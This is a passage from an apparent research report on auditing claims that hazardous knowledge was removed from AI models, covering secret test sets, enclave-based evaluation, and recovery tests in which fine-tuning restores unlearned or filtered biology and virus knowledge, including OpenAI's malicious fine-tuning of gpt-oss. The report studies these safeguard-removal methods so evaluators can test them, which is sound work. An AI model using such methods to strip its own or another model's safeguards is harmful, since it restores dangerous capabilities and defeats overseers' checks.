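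*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the Cambridge group, has the most detailed cost measurements. The group used an enclave that runs only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics processors that AI models normally use. Their test cost about 48 times as much as it would have on a graphics processor without an enclave. By their figures, the ordinary processor accounts for a factor of about 22 and the enclave for 2.2. They expect a version built on graphics processors with enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as 5 times. Nvidia has put the loss of speed from using an enclave on its H100 chip below 5%, a figure that Trask and colleagues cite but did not measure.

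To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress its weights. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Most of the drop came from the compression and the shorter inputs, since the compressed model scored about the same outside the enclave. Compression could therefore make a false removal claim look true by making the tested model seem less capable than the one customers use.

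The 2026 pilot was the first with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, ran the MLCommons prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Singapore's institute ran its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

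However, the protection was weaker than the design allows. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code stayed in the enclave without full inspection because replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not rebuild all of the system software to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's services signed and verified the enclave's report. An enclave is meant to protect its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not work together against them. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which AVERI was trying to hide its questions.

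The pilot also released the model's responses rather than only a score, and AVERI's staff decrypted them and graded them by hand. Hand grading makes sense for open-ended answers, but in a real test of weapons knowledge the responses could be as hazardous as the questions, and the evaluator would have to guard both.

All three pilots used fairly small models. The 2026 pilot ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Trask and colleagues say that the largest models will need clusters of protected chips. The timing of messages between those chips might reveal details of the model. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a similar system that tests medical AI on patient records.

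### What a published score gives away

Publishing only the total score reveals little about the questions. On a 100-question test, the total can take only 101 values, while a list of which questions the model got right can take 2^100. If the evaluator publishes results by topic, the developer can see which topics still need work, and an attacker can see where the model is most useful. Results for a topic with only a few questions are particularly revealing.

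A developer could learn more about a secret test by submitting many slightly different versions of a model and comparing their scores. It could also publish only the result that suits it. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one company had tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best scorer. A developer claiming to have removed a hazardous capability would be tempted to publish the lowest-scoring version instead. An evaluator can guard against both problems by limiting the number of runs and publishing every result.

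Adding a little random error to the score also helps keep the tests secret. The Government Digital Service's *using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot that added random noise to each count and hid any count below 5. If an evaluator added the same amount of noise to the number of correct answers, the published figure would be within 3 of the true one about 95% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, this would barely affect the verdict but would make it hard to tell whether the model had answered any particular question correctly. Hiding counts below 5 would be less suitable, because the developer is claiming a very low count. The evaluator could report "fewer than 5" instead.

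### Judging a test that outsiders cannot read

With a secret test, outsiders rely less on the developer and more on whoever wrote the questions. If the questions are too easy to get wrong, a model that still has the hazardous capability will answer incorrectly and pass the check.

An independent custodian, such as MLCommons in the 2026 pilot, can hold the questions so that the developer has no part in choosing them. The custodian must also control who else sees them. MLCommons bought its prompts from outside suppliers under strict confidentiality terms and did not share them widely even within its own working groups.

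Before the developer hands over the model, the custodian can publish a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the question file. Anyone later allowed to see the file can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody swapped in easier or harder questions. The custodian should add a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise someone with a suspected copy of the questions could use the fingerprint to check whether it is genuine. Schnabl and colleagues' system records fingerprints of the questions, the scoring code and the model in a public log alongside the result. Such a log shows that the test has not changed, but not whether it was a good test.

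Experts with security clearance could judge the quality of the questions by reading a random sample and checking that each one concerns the hazard, has a correct answer and cannot be solved from the answer options alone. If more than 5% of a large set were defective, a sample of 59 would contain no defective questions less than 5% of the time. If about a third of the questions had shortcuts, as in WMDP's biology set, a sample of ten would include at least one about 98% of the time. With access to the developer's forget set, the experts could also check whether it draws on the same sources as the questions.

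The custodian can also publish other models' scores on the same secret test, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-4 on their public test. If models known to be strong in the subject also fail, the test is too hard or badly built, and a low score from the developer's model does not support the removal claim.

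## Trying to restore the capability by further training

When a model does badly on a well-made secret test, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights in a form the questions do not bring out. An evaluator who can train the model further can use a recovery test to tell the difference. The evaluator trains the model on material from the removed subject, tests it at intervals, and plots the scores against the amount of training. If the score jumps after a handful of examples, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already, because so few examples cannot teach a whole subject. If the score climbs as slowly as it would in a similar model learning the subject for the first time, the knowledge was probably absent.

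### What counts as fast

Let E_tested be the amount of training the model needs to reach an agreed score, and E_new the amount that a comparable model needs if it never learned the subject. The evaluator wants to know the ratio

R = E_tested / E_new

The model is learning the subject from scratch if R is close to 1, and recovering knowledge it already had if R is close to 0.

E_new is hard to measure. A strong model picks up a new subject faster than a weak one, so the comparison model needs to be about as large as the tested model and as well trained in everything else. An evaluator who compared a large unlearned model with a small one that never learned the subject could mistake quick learning for memory. Many tests have no comparison model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that without one, the number of training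 steps to recovery cannot show whether the information was hidden or gone. The evaluator may also run out of budget before the model reaches the agreed score, and will then know only that E_tested is larger than the budget.

The result depends on many small choices, so the evaluator should write them down before the first run.

| Decide in advance | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Training material | Texts too close to the test questions simply teach the answers |
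| Amount of training (tokens, steps, computing time) | Someone hoping for a pass can stop early, and someone hoping for a fail can carry on until any model would have learned the subject |
| Training settings, and how many to try | One bad setting can make a hidden ability look absent |
| Test questions, and how often to score | With few measurements, the evaluator can give only a wide range for the point of recovery |
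| Comparison model, and the score that counts as recovered | Nobody can say whether the return was fast |
| A check of general ability | Heavy training can damage a model, which then scores low for the wrong reason |

It is easy to overlook how much the result depends on the training settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model modified with a technique designed to make harmful retraining difficult. After a wide enough search over settings, the model scored as well as the original did after the same training. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared toolkit of such attacks, with standard measures of harmful behaviour and general ability. Using it would leave evaluators less room to choose settings that favour the result they want.

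An evaluator without the weights has to fine-tune the model through the developer's service, where the developer can see the training texts and limit the amount of training. If training on real hazardous material restores the capability, the evaluator has to guard or delete the resulting dangerous model.

### Unlearned knowledge came back quickly

Deeb and Roger designed a test that does not need a comparison with E_new. They start with facts that the developer has tried to remove, such as the years of unconnected historical events, chosen so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others. They retrain the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining cannot teach the model the held-back facts, so if the model answers questions about them correctly, the unlearning did not remove them.

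Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the weights would look no different had the correct answer been the other year. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The score on the held-back facts serves as an estimate of it.

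Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They then divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so even a model that had lost all the knowledge would have a recovery rate well above zero. Even allowing for this, most of the supposedly removed knowledge was still there. When Deeb and Roger strengthened one method until it badly damaged the model's other knowledge, retraining still brought back much of what the method had hidden.

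They got a different result with invented birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning and then removed by unlearning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above what guessing would give. Developers sometimes demonstrate unlearning on made-up facts like these, which probably makes the method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining. As a control, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays was also retrained. It scored at most 31.2%, so the retraining had taught it almost nothing about the held-back birthdays.

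The test has two weaknesses. First, the facts may still be in the model even if the test fails to recover them, because the model might suppress each one separately, so that recovering some would not recover the others. Second, the test works for facts but not for skills, because training a model on some programming tasks makes it better at others whether or not it had the skill before. The same is presumably true of writing exploits, so the test is of little use for checking a claim like Anthropic's about Opus 4.7.

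In the same year, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, examined a 7-billion-parameter model whose score on the WMDP biology questions had fallen from 64% to 30% after the unlearning method published with WMDP was applied. A small amount of further training brought the score back above 60%, even when the training texts were harmless and did not cover the removed subject, so they could not have taught the model about dangerous pathogens. The team also restored the full score without any training, by a procedure similar to abliteration. They found broadly similar results for a model trained to refuse the same questions, and concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does. This fits the earlier sign that the same method had disrupted Yi-34B rather than simply removing knowledge from it.

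*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that training on ordinary web text restored unlearned biology knowledge, usually within 100 steps, so a routine update could restore it by accident. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) covers six unlearning methods and finds that they tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable, sometimes just by emphasizing the right keywords in a prompt, or to damage the model as a whole. An auditor should therefore doubt a claim that rests on unlearning alone until a recovery test supports it.

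Testing whether further training restores a capability is useful even for a closed model that customers cannot retrain, because the result can help predict whether prompts could also elicit the capability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on models that had undergone unlearning or safety training. Some attacks used clever prompts, and others changed the weights or the model's internal activity while it ran. The success of some, but not all, forms of tampering correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks, and a few underlying factors accounted for how well models withstood many different attacks. If further training restores a capability in a closed model, it is therefore more likely that some untried prompt would elicit it too. However, a prompt attack that works on one model may fail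 on another.

### Filtered models held out much longer

*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives the best evidence that filtering lasts longer than unlearning. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialised material. They trained one model on all of this data and the others on filtered versions.

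The filter used a list of terms that a language model had extracted from the 24,453 scientific documents in WMDP's forget set for biology. The strictest version dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In the final stage, a gentler version passed the flagged documents to a second program, which restored the harmless ones. Because filtering left less text, the filtered models trained on some of it twice to match the other models' token count.

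For comparison, the team protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. They tried circuit breaking alone and with extra training to resist attacks on that internal processing.

Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered scores more on multiple-choice questions that the models could not solve from the answer options alone. When the team showed the models no options and measured the probability they gave each answer separately, filtering lowered scores more, to close to chance. Neither method did much harm to general knowledge.

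The team then trained the models on the forget set for two passes, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this training throughout, more than ten times as much as the models with post-training safeguards could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not restore the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

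This is good evidence that the capability is absent, but weaker evidence that the model is safe. The 305 million tokens were only about 0.06% of what the models had seen in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run a few thousand more. They expect getting good training material to be harder than running more steps, since even the harmless WMDP material took costly expert work, and hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble.

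Later researchers have sometimes misread this result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) says that 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, and estimates from this that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. But the filtered models had still not regained that performance when the original experiment ended, so recovery would cost more than the estimate, by an unknown amount.

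The models were also weak to begin with. The team stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They removed many of the questions that models can answer by guessing, but the unfiltered model still had only modest knowledge for the filter to prevent. The result may not hold for a much more capable model, which could work out more from related subjects.

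In the same study, the team tried to strengthen the filtered models by training them on versions of the forget documents rewritten to contain false biology. The models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up instead. The false texts should not have taught them correct facts, and the team suspects that the texts made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions. A rising score in a recovery test could have the same cause, so an evaluator should include a control run on material that sounds plausible but teaches nothing true.

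The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models these questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no model withstood further training combined with the abstract. A filtered model can therefore still help with a hazardous task if someone pastes in the right paper. A person with a search tool could find the paper without the model, as O'Brien and colleagues note, but someone who cannot understand the paper might still need the model to explain it.

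### Putting viruses back into biology models

Developers of specialised biology models rely heavily on filtering training data, and their models are usually open-weight, so outsiders can run recovery tests without permission. The best-known case is Evo 2, which predicts and writes DNA sequences. Scientists at the Arc Institute, Nvidia and several universities built it, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, and trained it on genomes from across the living world. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the scientists behind the Evo models, told The New York Times (2026).

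In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could undo the exclusion. They collected 122 genomes of harmful viruses that infect humans, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 further on 110 of them and kept 12 for testing. As a control, they trained a second copy on 181 genomes of bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next letter of a sequence better. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each an equal chance has a perplexity of 4.

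| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the 110 training viruses | On the 12 held-back viruses |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Trained on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Trained on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The released model was close to blind guessing on human viruses, so the exclusion had clearly had an effect. The large drop to 2.16 is weak evidence of recovery, because a model can memorise sequences it has just been trained on. The improvement on the held-back viruses was small, and the difference from the bacteriophage control was not statistically significant. The control also shows that some of the gain was unrelated to human viruses. Black and colleagues had shortened the sequence length the model could read at once, which may have damaged it, and any further training might have repaired some of that damage.

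Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. None of the models had been trained on this virus. The version trained on human viruses ranked an escape mutation above another mutation 59% of the time, while the other two did no better than chance. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scores about 80%. So the training restored, or perhaps created, a weak ability, well short of that of specialised software. They withheld their code and some details of the method because of the hazard.

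In a second outside test, the capability returned much faster. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, trained Evo 2 on viruses from one genus (a group of closely related species) while holding back one species, and did this for two genera. Within 50 steps, taking less than one hour on a single H100 chip, perplexity on the held-back species had fallen to the level of a reference set of sequences. But related species share much of their DNA, so training on one teaches a model a good deal about the next. By Deeb and Roger's standard, the result therefore does not show that the model had retained the knowledge. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, an account of the same work, suggests that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers. Fifty steps of training on close relatives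 cannot separate that explanation from quick learning, though the difference would not matter to someone who wanted to misuse the model.

Neither test could show how much of the lost ability had returned, because no outsider had a version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included. Aaron Maiwald and his colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models. They used the design of ESM-2, a family of models that predict protein sequences, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one model on all the proteins and others without the viral ones. They counted a filtered model as recovered when it performed as well on viral proteins as the unfiltered model of the same size.

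All the filtered models recovered. Maiwald and colleagues scored them only every few hundred steps, so they give each cost as a range. The largest model was the most expensive to restore, at $47 to $79 of computing time. Larger models learned faster per step, but filtering had set them back more, so their recovery cost more. The medium-sized model, with 650 million parameters, needed roughly a quarter of the largest model's computing, and the smallest models had recovered by the first measurement. The further training slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

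The protein models recovered within about 1.4 billion tokens of further training, equal to 0.4% of their original training. That share is about eight times what O'Brien's team used to attack its filtered language models. Proteins and English text are too different for a close comparison, but the protein result makes it quite possible that the language models would also have recovered under a longer attack.

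It also shows that a removal claim can be true and still offer little protection. The filtered models did lack the ability, since they were not trained on the viral proteins and performed worse than their unfiltered counterparts. Restoring the ability cost less than $80 because the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for proteins but might not be for other hazardous subjects. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher who worked on the Evo 2 test with Black, told Axios (2026), in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that it should not be posted for anonymous use. The skill needed is also falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says AI coding assistants increase the risk in several ways, including by helping people remove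 safeguards from open biology models.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran the most ambitious test of this kind that a developer had described. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls it malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-reward method common in post-training.

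OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while answering questions from public and internal datasets. Because the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had another model insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

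In biology, the scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests but did worse on the others, and it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 overall. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. It completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Based on these results, OpenAI stated that the fine-tuned model stayed below its "High" threshold, as its internal Safety Advisory Group had concluded. OpenAI had put o3 below that threshold too.

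This test measured how dangerous the model could become. It was not a recovery test of OpenAI's filter, because Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents the filter removed or compare its progress with a reference curve. They list adding those documents back among the steps that might have raised the scores further.

Wallace and colleagues made one attempt to measure how changes to the training data affected gpt-oss. Besides filtering the data, OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used for pretraining. Its model o4-mini had not had the same reduction but was about as good as gpt-oss in general, so it should have been better at biology if the reduction had worked. Once both models had stopped refusing, they performed about equally, and the researchers conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect. The comparison is rough because the models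 differ in other ways, but the best available evidence from OpenAI does not show that removing data made gpt-oss less capable.

OpenAI was well placed to run a strong attack because it had its own training software, a large budget, expert-made datasets and the filtered documents. No outside evaluator is likely to have all of these. But OpenAI also chose the data, the settings and when to stop, and a high score would have been a reason to cancel or delay its own release. It published only a general description of the training and kept the fine-tuned versions to itself. That was sensible given the harm they could cause, but outsiders cannot repeat the attack or look for a better one. SecureBio ran tests and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave feedback, but OpenAI decided what to do with their advice. The attacked version was also a near-final one, not quite the model that OpenAI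 released.

An outsider could remove most of these doubts by settling the choices in the table above before the developer starts, and by having the developer supply the computing power and the withheld documents. For a closed model, this can happen whenever the developer agrees. Anyone can run a recovery test on an open-weight model once the weights are public, but if the result is bad, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

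## Comparing the model with a version that kept the hazardous data

A removal claim is about the difference between the model the developer released and the one it would have released without the filter or the unlearning. To measure that difference, an evaluator has to test a second model, called a reference, whose training differs from the released model's in a known way.

A reference that kept the hazardous data shows how much the procedure took away. A reference that never had the data shows how much the procedure left behind. With both, the evaluator can work out what share of the capability the developer removed:

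share removed = (S_kept − S_released) / (S_kept − S_never)

Here S_kept is the score of the model that kept the data, S_never the score of the model that never had it, and S_released the score of the released model. The share is 1 if the released model scores the same as the model that never had the data, and 0 if the removal procedure did not change the score. Researchers who don't have a model that never had the data usually use the score from random guessing instead.

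| How the developer removed the capability | Reference that kept the data | Reference that never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | The pre-removal checkpoint, which costs only storage | A model retrained without the data |
| Data filtering | An unfiltered twin, which costs a second training run | The released model itself, if the filter missed nothing |
| Leaving training out | The same model with the missing training added | The released model itself, if nothing else taught it the skill |

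Retraining without the data is the textbook standard for unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), defines exact unlearning as producing weights with the same probability distribution as retraining would, so agreement between the two models on a finite list of prompts is not enough. This definition works when someone asks a company to delete particular documents. But Xu and colleagues note that a capability may come from records nobody has identified, and that a forget set assembled for convenience can miss some of them. To produce a model that never learned to write exploits, a developer would first have to know which training documents teach that skill.

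For filtering, the cost of a second training run means that researchers have mostly trained unfiltered twins at small sizes.

### Anthropic's filtered and unfiltered pairs

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from ordinary data, and the other from data without the documents that a filter had flagged as harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both models saw the same number of documents, because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool to replace the documents the filter removed.

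The headline result is that filtering cut performance on hazardous questions by "33% relative". On WMDP questions, a model that Anthropic describes only as medium-sized scored 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it. Guessing gives 25%, and Anthropic counts only the part of the score above that:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's margin over guessing was two-thirds that of the version that kept the hazardous data. It answered about three fewer questions correctly out of every hundred.

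The 33% reduction depends heavily on the assumption that a model ignorant of the subject scores 25%. If it scored 28%, perhaps because some wrong options are easy to rule out, the reduction would be 51%, and at 30% it would be 78%. The experiment included no model known to be ignorant of the subject, so nobody can say which figure is right. Both models scored below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues report for always choosing the longest answer on WMDP's biology questions. The unfiltered twin evidently knew very little about the subject, so the filter could not have prevented much learning.

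Some of the measured reduction may also be due to chance. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.4 points for each score. If that is one standard error, the reduction could easily be anywhere from about 28% to 39%. The researchers also used WMDP scores both to choose among several filters and cut-offs and to report the result, which tends to exaggerate the effect of the chosen combination. They found no significant loss on the ordinary benchmarks at the chosen cut-off, though the mathematics results were noisy.

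An evaluator needs the unfiltered twin as well as a description of the filter, because a developer's published test scores can make a worse filter look like the better one. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on artificial documents, including a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what to flag. They graded each by F1 score, which combines how much hazardous material a classifier catches with how often its flags are right, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model they eventually used scored 0.94. But when they filtered with both in sequence, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than its unfiltered twin. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial ones.

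The size of the drop is also a poor guide to how long it will last. The unlearning method published with WMDP cut Yi-34B's score from 76% to 31%. By Anthropic's formula, that removed 88% of the model's margin over guessing, compared with the 33% that filtering removed. Yet recovery tests quickly undid this kind of unlearning, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted recovery. Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the lost capability further training would restore in their own models, leaving that to future work.

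### Whether small twins can vouch for large models

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long textbook chapter because of one dangerous page or keep the page along with the chapter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. A small classifier flagged the tokens it judged to be about the unwanted subject. In one version, the model still read the flagged tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaced each flagged token, so the model never saw it.

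Rathi and Radford could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the models good at biology. They trained filtered and unfiltered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model with token removal, and about one-thirtieth with document filtering. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their other abilities suffered little, apart from a slight loss in biology under token filtering.

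For both kinds of filtering, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. If that trend continued, comparing a small filtered model with its unfiltered version would understate the effect of the same filter on a large model, and an auditor could treat the small-scale result as a minimum.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful of documents it finds with a search tool during use. They want researchers to extend the measurements beyond 7 billion parameters. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion, more than sixty times as many as their largest model.

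The result also depends on the quality of the filter. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Hazardous biology is a smaller subject than medicine and has a less distinctive vocabulary, most of which it shares with harmless research, so a classifier would probably make more mistakes on it.

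The measure of success also matters, because a model that predicts medical text badly may still be able to carry out a task. Rathi and Radford gave exam questions only to their largest models, because the smaller ones did too badly, even without a filter, to show any effect. Anthropic's pair had nearly the same problem. An unfiltered version small enough to be practical to train may be too weak to have the capability in question, and then the comparison can't show whether the filter would have prevented it.

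Results on resistance to further training also differed between the studies. In Rathi and Radford's test, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much medical text as an unlearned model to catch up with the unfiltered one, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. In *Deep Ignorance*, document filtering was more than ten times as resistant as other safeguards. The two studies used different subjects and compared filtering with different safeguards, so size may not explain the gap. An auditor who had only the first study would have thought document filtering barely better than unlearning.

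Pairs of filtered and unfiltered twins at several sizes would be more informative than one pair. The auditor could plot the unfiltered models' scores against their size, extend the line to the size of the released model, and see how far below it the released model scores. This works only if the line stays straight, and dangerous skills may appear suddenly as models grow. If the largest filtered twins already score closer to the line than the smaller ones, the auditor has some warning of the reversal that Rathi and Radford describe.

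Developers might also produce a full-size reference model for their own purposes. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a fully capable one. The company could make the capable model by training the filtered one further on the material it had held back, without a second run from scratch. The result would not be quite the same as a model trained on that material from the start, but it would give an evaluator a far better reference than a model one-sixtieth of the size.

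### Testing the comparison before using it

An evaluator with the right reference model can still compare the two models on the wrong data. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) shows how this happens in a related problem, where someone asks for particular records to be deleted from a model that a company fine-tuned on them.

Auditors often check whether training data has been deleted from a model with a membership test, which uses the model's behaviour to estimate whether a text was in its training data. They run the test on the deleted records and on records the model was never trained on. The result is an AUC, the probability that the test scores a random deleted record higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance at separating the two groups, and auditors commonly take this as a sign that the deletion worked.

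Gulati and Wunder tested that reading on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using one collection of scientific abstracts and one of book passages. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 records and picked 200 of them to delete. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on only the other 800. This exactly retrained model cannot have learned anything from the 200 records during fine-tuning, so the correct result of the membership test is known in advance.

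Gulati and Wunder also separate three levels of access and compare detection methods only within the same level, because a method with more access should be expected to do better. An evaluator of the released model sees only its outputs, or how well it predicts a given text. An authorised auditor also has the checkpoint from before the deletion. A white-box auditor can inspect the weights as well.

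The audit then goes as follows:

1. Run the membership test on the exactly retrained model. Averaged over three training runs, the AUC must fall between 0.45 and 0.55. If it does not, the auditor rejects the comparison and draws no conclusion from it about any unlearning method.
2. Measure how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. Repeat the original fine-tuning with different random numbers and, separately, train the model a little further on 200 new records.
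3. Judge each unlearned model on four conditions at once. Its AUC must lie in the same band. Its error in predicting the deleted records must have risen by at least half as much as exact retraining raised it, while its error on the retained records moves by no more than a fifth of that amount. Its perplexity on other text may rise by at most 10%. Finally, the training must not have broken down numerically.

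The first step caught a serious problem.

| Records used for comparison | AUC for retrained Llama | AUC for retrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts, unseen set from the benchmark | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Books, unseen set from the benchmark | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| Books, unseen records from the same pool as the deleted ones | not run | 0.523 |

When run on books, the test distinguished the deleted records from the unseen ones even though the model had never been fine-tuned on either. An auditor without the retrained model would have accused an honest developer of failing to delete the data. The original model had probably not seen the benchmark's "unseen" books in pretraining, and they came from a different population than the deleted ones. The test was partly detecting that difference. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the "unseen" books with unused ones from the same pool as the deleted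 records, the AUC for Qwen moved from 0.257 to 0.523, inside the band. They devised this fix after seeing the failure and tried it only on Qwen, so it supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. A simpler check on the original model, before any fine-tuning, had given an AUC of about 0.46, which did not reveal the problem.

In the second step, repeating the fine-tuning with new random numbers barely changed the error on the 200 records. A routine update that deleted nothing changed the error 13% as much as exact retraining did for the abstracts, and 6% as much for the books.

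In the third step, Gulati and Wunder tried three families of unlearning methods on Llama and the abstracts, where the comparison was valid. Exact retraining met all the conditions in all three runs, but none of the unlearning methods did in any configuration they tested. Gentle settings changed the model too little, and strong ones damaged it. For one method, four of the seven strengths tested gave an average AUC within the band, so an auditor who looked only at membership would have passed them. But those models were within the band because they no longer worked. Their perplexity on the retained records had risen at least twelvefold, and in the worst case by a factor of nearly 50 million.

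The methods failed in these configurations on small models, but that does not prove they can never work. Gulati and Wunder chose the band and the other cut-offs as practical tolerances rather than deriving them statistically.

More importantly, the audit checks whether specific records were deleted, not whether dangerous skills were removed. Removing the influence of 200 virology papers could still leave a model with virology knowledge learned from the rest of the literature. The audit also needs a known list of records and an affordable way to retrain without them, and Gulati and Wunder say that an evaluator has neither when the pretraining corpus is unknown.

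The first two steps are still useful for removal claims. Before trusting a hazardous-knowledge test, an evaluator could run it on a model that was not trained on the subject and discard it if that model does well. The evaluator could also ask for two unfiltered models that differ only in their random seeds. If their scores differ by a couple of points, a 2.9-point gap between filtered and unfiltered models, like Anthropic's, is weak evidence that the filter had any effect.

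### Comparing two checkpoints text by text

With a pre-removal checkpoint, an evaluator can compare how the two models process a text as well as how they answer questions. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, train simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether a text belonged to the forget set. They then split what the original model's activity reveals about this into two parts:

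information before unlearning = erased information + residual information

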